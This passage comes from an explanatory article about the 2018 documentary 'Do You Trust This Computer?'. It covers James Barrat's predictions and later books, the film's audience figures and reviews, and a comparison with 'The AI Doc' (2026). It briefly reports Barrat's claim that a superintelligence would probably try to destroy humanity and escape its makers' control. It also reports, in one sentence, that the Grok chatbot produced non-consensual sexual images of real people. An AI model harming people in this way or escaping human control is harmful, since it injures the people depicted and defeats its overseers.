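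AI could do a large share of a company's research without speeding it up much. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go about 1.33 times as fast (1 divided by 0.75), which is far from the pace of the Busy Child. If AI did 90 per cent of the work, the research would go ten times as fast.

An open letter in March 2023 partly tested Barrat's prediction that nobody would stop. In it, the Future of Life Institute, whose private dinner appears in the film, asked AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk, Russell and Tegmark signed the letter. No leading developer paused in response, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

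Barrat's prediction was about the moment when AI reaches human level. GPT-4 was well short of that, so the letter isn't an exact test of his prediction, but the response to the letter is what he would have expected.

The last step in his argument has held up less well. He said that the people present would be "really just excited about the technology" and would not anticipate losing control. This already described OpenAI poorly in April 2018, the month the film was released, when the company published a charter expressing concern about a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. Developers now describe the danger openly and keep building. Vinge's comparison and Good's lemmings explain this better than excitement does, because a company that fears its rivals may keep going even when it also fears the technology.

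### What Barrat has said since

Barrat returned to the subject in the new 2023 edition of *Our Final Invention*. In a blurb on Boost Insights, the publisher credits the book with predicting much of the "intelligence explosion" then "ripping through our culture". This stretches Good's term, which refers to machines designing better machines, not the rapid spread of chatbots. In a new preface, Barrat welcomed the fact that so many researchers had come to share his concerns, but wrote that he was frightened and blamed technology executives for releasing powerful language models to the public.

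Barrat's next book was *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything*. Macmillan Speakers, which belongs to the same group as the book's publisher, St. Martin's Press, gives its publication date as 2 September 2025, while NetGalley's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a listing for advance readers, gives 16 September. Macmillan's date is the better one to use, although its page was written before publication and the date could have changed afterwards.

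Barrat's book *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers much of what his film passages leave out. Its contents list has three chapters on the explosion, followed by one on the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. His conclusion is also much stronger than the one he gave on screen. According to Publishers Weekly, he argues that generative AI could lead to a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than humans, which would probably try to destroy them. He also writes that technology companies have "chained themselves" to systems they can't fully control.

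## How the film was received

### Release and audience

*Do You Trust This Computer?* premiered on Thursday 5 April 2018 at the Monica Film Center in Los Angeles, according to GeekWire and Digital Trends' *Documentary ‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ free to stream* (2018). Musk then paid for anyone in the world to stream the film free until Sunday night because he thought it was important for many people to see it. Ducharme reported in Fortune, in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (2018), that Musk promoted the film to his Twitter followers by claiming that nothing would affect humanity's future more than "digital super-intelligence".

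On the Saturday, Musk tweeted that the film had had five million views in 36 hours, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary* (2018). The figure is his own, and he doesn't seem to have explained what he meant by a view. At least one journalist found a link to the free stream on Facebook, which counted a video as viewed after three seconds.

The producers later told Messenger Mountain News that the film's website had attracted 14 million visitors and that the film had been viewed 1.4 million times. The newspaper published these figures after the European premiere on 2 June, so they cover a longer period than Musk's, yet the number of viewings is only 28 per cent of his total. Musk may have counted every time the video started, while the producers may have counted something closer to full viewings. Unauthorised copies make the audience even harder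 to estimate. On 9 April, when the film cost $3.99 to rent, a post on the blog The Loop noted that the whole film was on YouTube, probably as a bootleg.

Even 1.4 million viewings is a lot for a documentary with such a small cinema release. The New York run began on 17 August at Cinema Village and lasted a week, but it brought a second round of reviews, including in the *New York Times* and the *Hollywood Reporter*.

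### What the critics thought

Rotten Tomatoes, which sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable, gives the film 69 per cent, based on nine favourable reviews out of 13. If one critic changed their mind, the score would move by almost eight points. The audience score of 85 per cent comes from fewer than 50 ratings. IMDb has a larger sample, with an average of 7.3 out of 10 from about 1,700 votes, but those voters may not be typical viewers. The featured reviewer there found the film through Musk's Twitter account.

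Ken Jaworowski of the *New York Times* called the film "a sleek and engaging watch". John DeFore of the *Hollywood Reporter* thought it more thoughtful than some earlier films on the subject, though it strained somewhat to contain so much material. Alan Ng of *Film Threat* gave it eight out of ten and found everyone in it credible. David Farnor of VODzilla.co rated his fear instead of the film's quality, giving a 5 before watching and a 7 afterwards.

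Several critics liked the film as an introduction but found it shallow. The Los Angeles Times reviewer, Noel Murray, called it lively but "breezy to a fault" and thought that people who already followed the debate would learn little. Daphne Howland wrote in Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, “Do You Trust This Computer?”* that it went no deeper than the Sunday papers. She also wanted more on how Silicon Valley's lack of diversity affects what goes into its machines. Flick Filosopher's *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review* criticized the film for conflating the problem of machines that surpass people with the separate problem of companies that misuse people's data.

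The lack of remedies bothered even some reviewers who enjoyed the film. Roger Moore of Movie Nation wrote that it lacked the "action" step that usually ends a persuasive speech. The blog J.B. Spins objected that the film criticizes the lack of AI regulation without proposing any. The film does include the 2015 open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, but Nonfics pointed out that Paine puts it in the middle, where viewers can easily take it for a lost cause, and ends with the advice to merge with AI.

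Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing* goes further and faults the questions Paine asked. Most interviewees describe what will happen, but the reviewer wanted to know why it must happen. Many of them ran or advised AI businesses, yet Paine did not press them on what those businesses were doing to prevent the future they feared. For example, the film shows Rana el Kaliouby teaching first graders how her company's software reads their smiles, but doesn't mention that the company was developing it to help advertisers. Sean Gourley talks about lost jobs, but not about his company Primer, whose early customers included Walmart and the CIA's investment arm.

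The Verge published the most detailed criticism, which miTech-update's *This Elon Musk-Approved Documentary Focuses on the Wrong Bits of AI* (2018) reproduces. The reviewer accepted that superintelligence might be a threat but thought it should not overshadow the harm AI was already doing. He or she compared the film to a documentary on city violence that tells people to forget muggings because a neighbour could be building a nuclear bomb. The reviewer also described one example Paine could have used, a Google program for filtering online comments that rated the sentence "I am a gay black woman" 87 per cent toxic. Telescope Film, a site that collects reviews, quotes the Verge's verdict that the film is "more misleading than informative".

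The criticism is only partly fair. Superintelligence takes up much of reel four and returns at the end, but most of reel five is about things that had already happened, such as the flash crash and the use of Facebook data in elections. In that reel, Nolan says AI "won't have to actually be that smart" to disrupt civilisation. The Verge has a stronger case on omissions, since nobody in The Film Collaborative's dialogue list mentions biased algorithms in criminal sentencing or hiring, two of the review's main examples.

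The Verge also counted 23 men among the 26 experts, which matches the cast list. The three women are el Kaliouby, Christine Fox and Shivon Zilis. Timnit Gebru, then an AI researcher at Microsoft, had joked on Twitter that such a male cast was a "difficult feat to achieve". The reviewer noted that Paine often uses street interviews with women and children to represent naive trust in computers, then cuts to male experts.

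### How the objections apply to Barrat

Vice's complaint about business interests doesn't apply to Barrat, who wasn't responsible for an AI company. He had a book to sell, though, so alarm was good for his career. His claims should be checked carefully for that reason, but he could not change how any company built its machines.

The objection about inevitability applies well to Barrat. He says drivers are "unemployed soon", data entry workers "are going to be jobless", and people who treat machines like children will "pay the price". In his nine passages, he never mentions anything that a government, a company or a viewer could do. Barrat had argued elsewhere for a science of understanding superintelligent machines, so either he left this out of the interview or Paine cut it.

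Barrat's claim that nobody will stop research at human level is a prediction about people's choices, and people can choose differently. One reader in the Slashdot discussion wrote that no country will stop developing smart weapons on the assumption that its rivals will stop too, which supports Barrat's prediction. Another replied that an alternative to stopping is to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals that match human ones. The reader wrote that this might be "very, very hard", but that doesn't make it impossible. Barrat's last passage in the film is compatible with that answer, because he faults enthusiasts for not anticipating a loss of control, which implies that anticipating it might help.

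The Verge's review reassures readers that, according to many experts, present technology cannot create conscious machines. Barrat's submarine comparison is a good reply to this. Another Slashdot reader made the same point more directly, arguing that software does not need self-awareness to do its job or to do harm.

Barrat says more about jobs than about superintelligence, so he is also a poor example of superintelligence crowding out everything else. The Verge's reviewer even lists the film's discussion of automation and inequality among its worthwhile parts, and most of that discussion comes from Barrat. A voice in the opening montage mentions "greater inequalities", but he is the only interviewee who predicts a wider gap between rich and poor.

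Murray wrote that the interviewees "aren't given time to cover more than the basics". This criticism applies to Barrat as much as to anyone in the film, since he gives job totals without a source and does not explain his warning about superintelligence.

### Crying wolf

Paine anticipates the charge of scaremongering in the film's first minutes, when Nolan says that Hollywood has "cried wolf enough times" for the public to stop paying attention, and that people are about to be "blindsided". The Verge's reviewer used Nolan's warning to criticize Paine, writing that after it the film starts and "the shouting begins".

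Nolan's remark explains why people might ignore a real danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real. Paine also weakens the remark by placing it right after a *Terminator 2* clip of a robot crushing a human skull, the sort of image Nolan blames. The Critical Movie Critics' reviewer thought the subject was important enough to hold an audience without such effects, and found that loud music under about two-thirds of the film made the warnings less effective.

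### Press notice of Barrat

The reviews in the Los Angeles Times, Vice, Village Voice and the Verge do not name Barrat. Film Threat, VODzilla.co and Combustible Celluloid include him only in their cast lists. No published review appears to assess his argument, and he does not seem to have commented publicly on the film.

GeekWire names Barrat and *Our Final Invention* in a list of the film's cautionary voices. The list also includes Kurzweil, one of the film's most optimistic speakers.

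CleanTechnica gives Barrat the most attention. Steve Bakker quotes his remark about Google's "Manhattan project" in a passage on whether people should worry about the companies building AI as well as the machines. Bakker concludes that trusting a computer also means trusting other people. The second quotation, about machines that "won't be warm and fuzzy", appears without comment in a list of contributors at the end.

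Some coverage of the film repeated Barrat's claims without crediting him. Movie Nation states his totals for drivers and data entry workers as fact and without attribution, although the data entry figure is far too high. Vice's reviewer credits Gourley with the point that AI will displace "millions of workers". Gourley does talk about displacement, but he gives no number in the dialogue list, where only Barrat and, in the opening montage, Jerry Kaplan speak of millions. In 2025, Cybercrime Magazine called Paine "way ahead of his time", partly because the film had predicted that robots would displace millions of workers.

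Musk received far more coverage than Barrat. Screen time doesn't explain the difference, as Musk speaks only about 40 per cent more words, but he was famous, had paid for the free weekend, and had the most quotable line. His warning of an "immortal dictator" appears in GeekWire, Digital Trends, Slashdot, the Verge and Ducharme's article. GeekWire and the Verge also connected his advice to merge with AI to Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and the Verge's reviewer thought this made his enthusiasm "somewhat biased".

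### Comparison with *The AI Doc*

In *The AI Doc* (2026), Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell put similar questions to more people. Roher was about to become a father and wanted to know what sort of world his child would live in. According to Sundance Institute's *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, he interviewed more than 40 experts after his team held preliminary interviews with about 140.

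Roher's choice of interviewees partly answers the objections made to Paine's film in 2018. He questioned the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the kind of people Vice's reviewer had wanted Paine to press, although Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not take part. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* lists several researchers and writers on AI ethics in the cast, including Emily Bender, Deborah Raji and Gebru. Gebru had mocked the male line-up of Paine's film.

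Many critics had thought Paine's film too frightening, whereas TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* calls Roher's an "unproductive both-sides documentary", and Techdirt made a similar charge in its title. Adding people who disagree does not help viewers much if nobody tests their claims, and Screen Daily complained that the optimists, such as Guillaume Verdon of the AI company Extropic, mostly deliver "a facile sales pitch".

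TheWrap's reviewer thought *The AI Doc* tried to cover everything, much as critics had said of Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* The reviewer also noted that events had already overtaken *The AI Doc*, since it was finished before Musk's chatbot Grok began producing sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. In 2018, Nonfics had similarly predicted that Paine's film would be at least partly obsolete within months.

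Fox News also praised *The AI Doc* in familiar terms, calling it a "timely crash course", much as Murray had described Paine's film as a lively introduction. But reviewers were now less amused by the most alarming predictions. In 2018, GeekWire had assured readers that the outcome would be more nuanced than a "Terminator" prequel. RogerEbert.com's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* opens with the campaigner Tristan Harris saying he has friends working on AI risk who expect that their children "won't see high school", and the reviewer apologises for passing this on in a film review.
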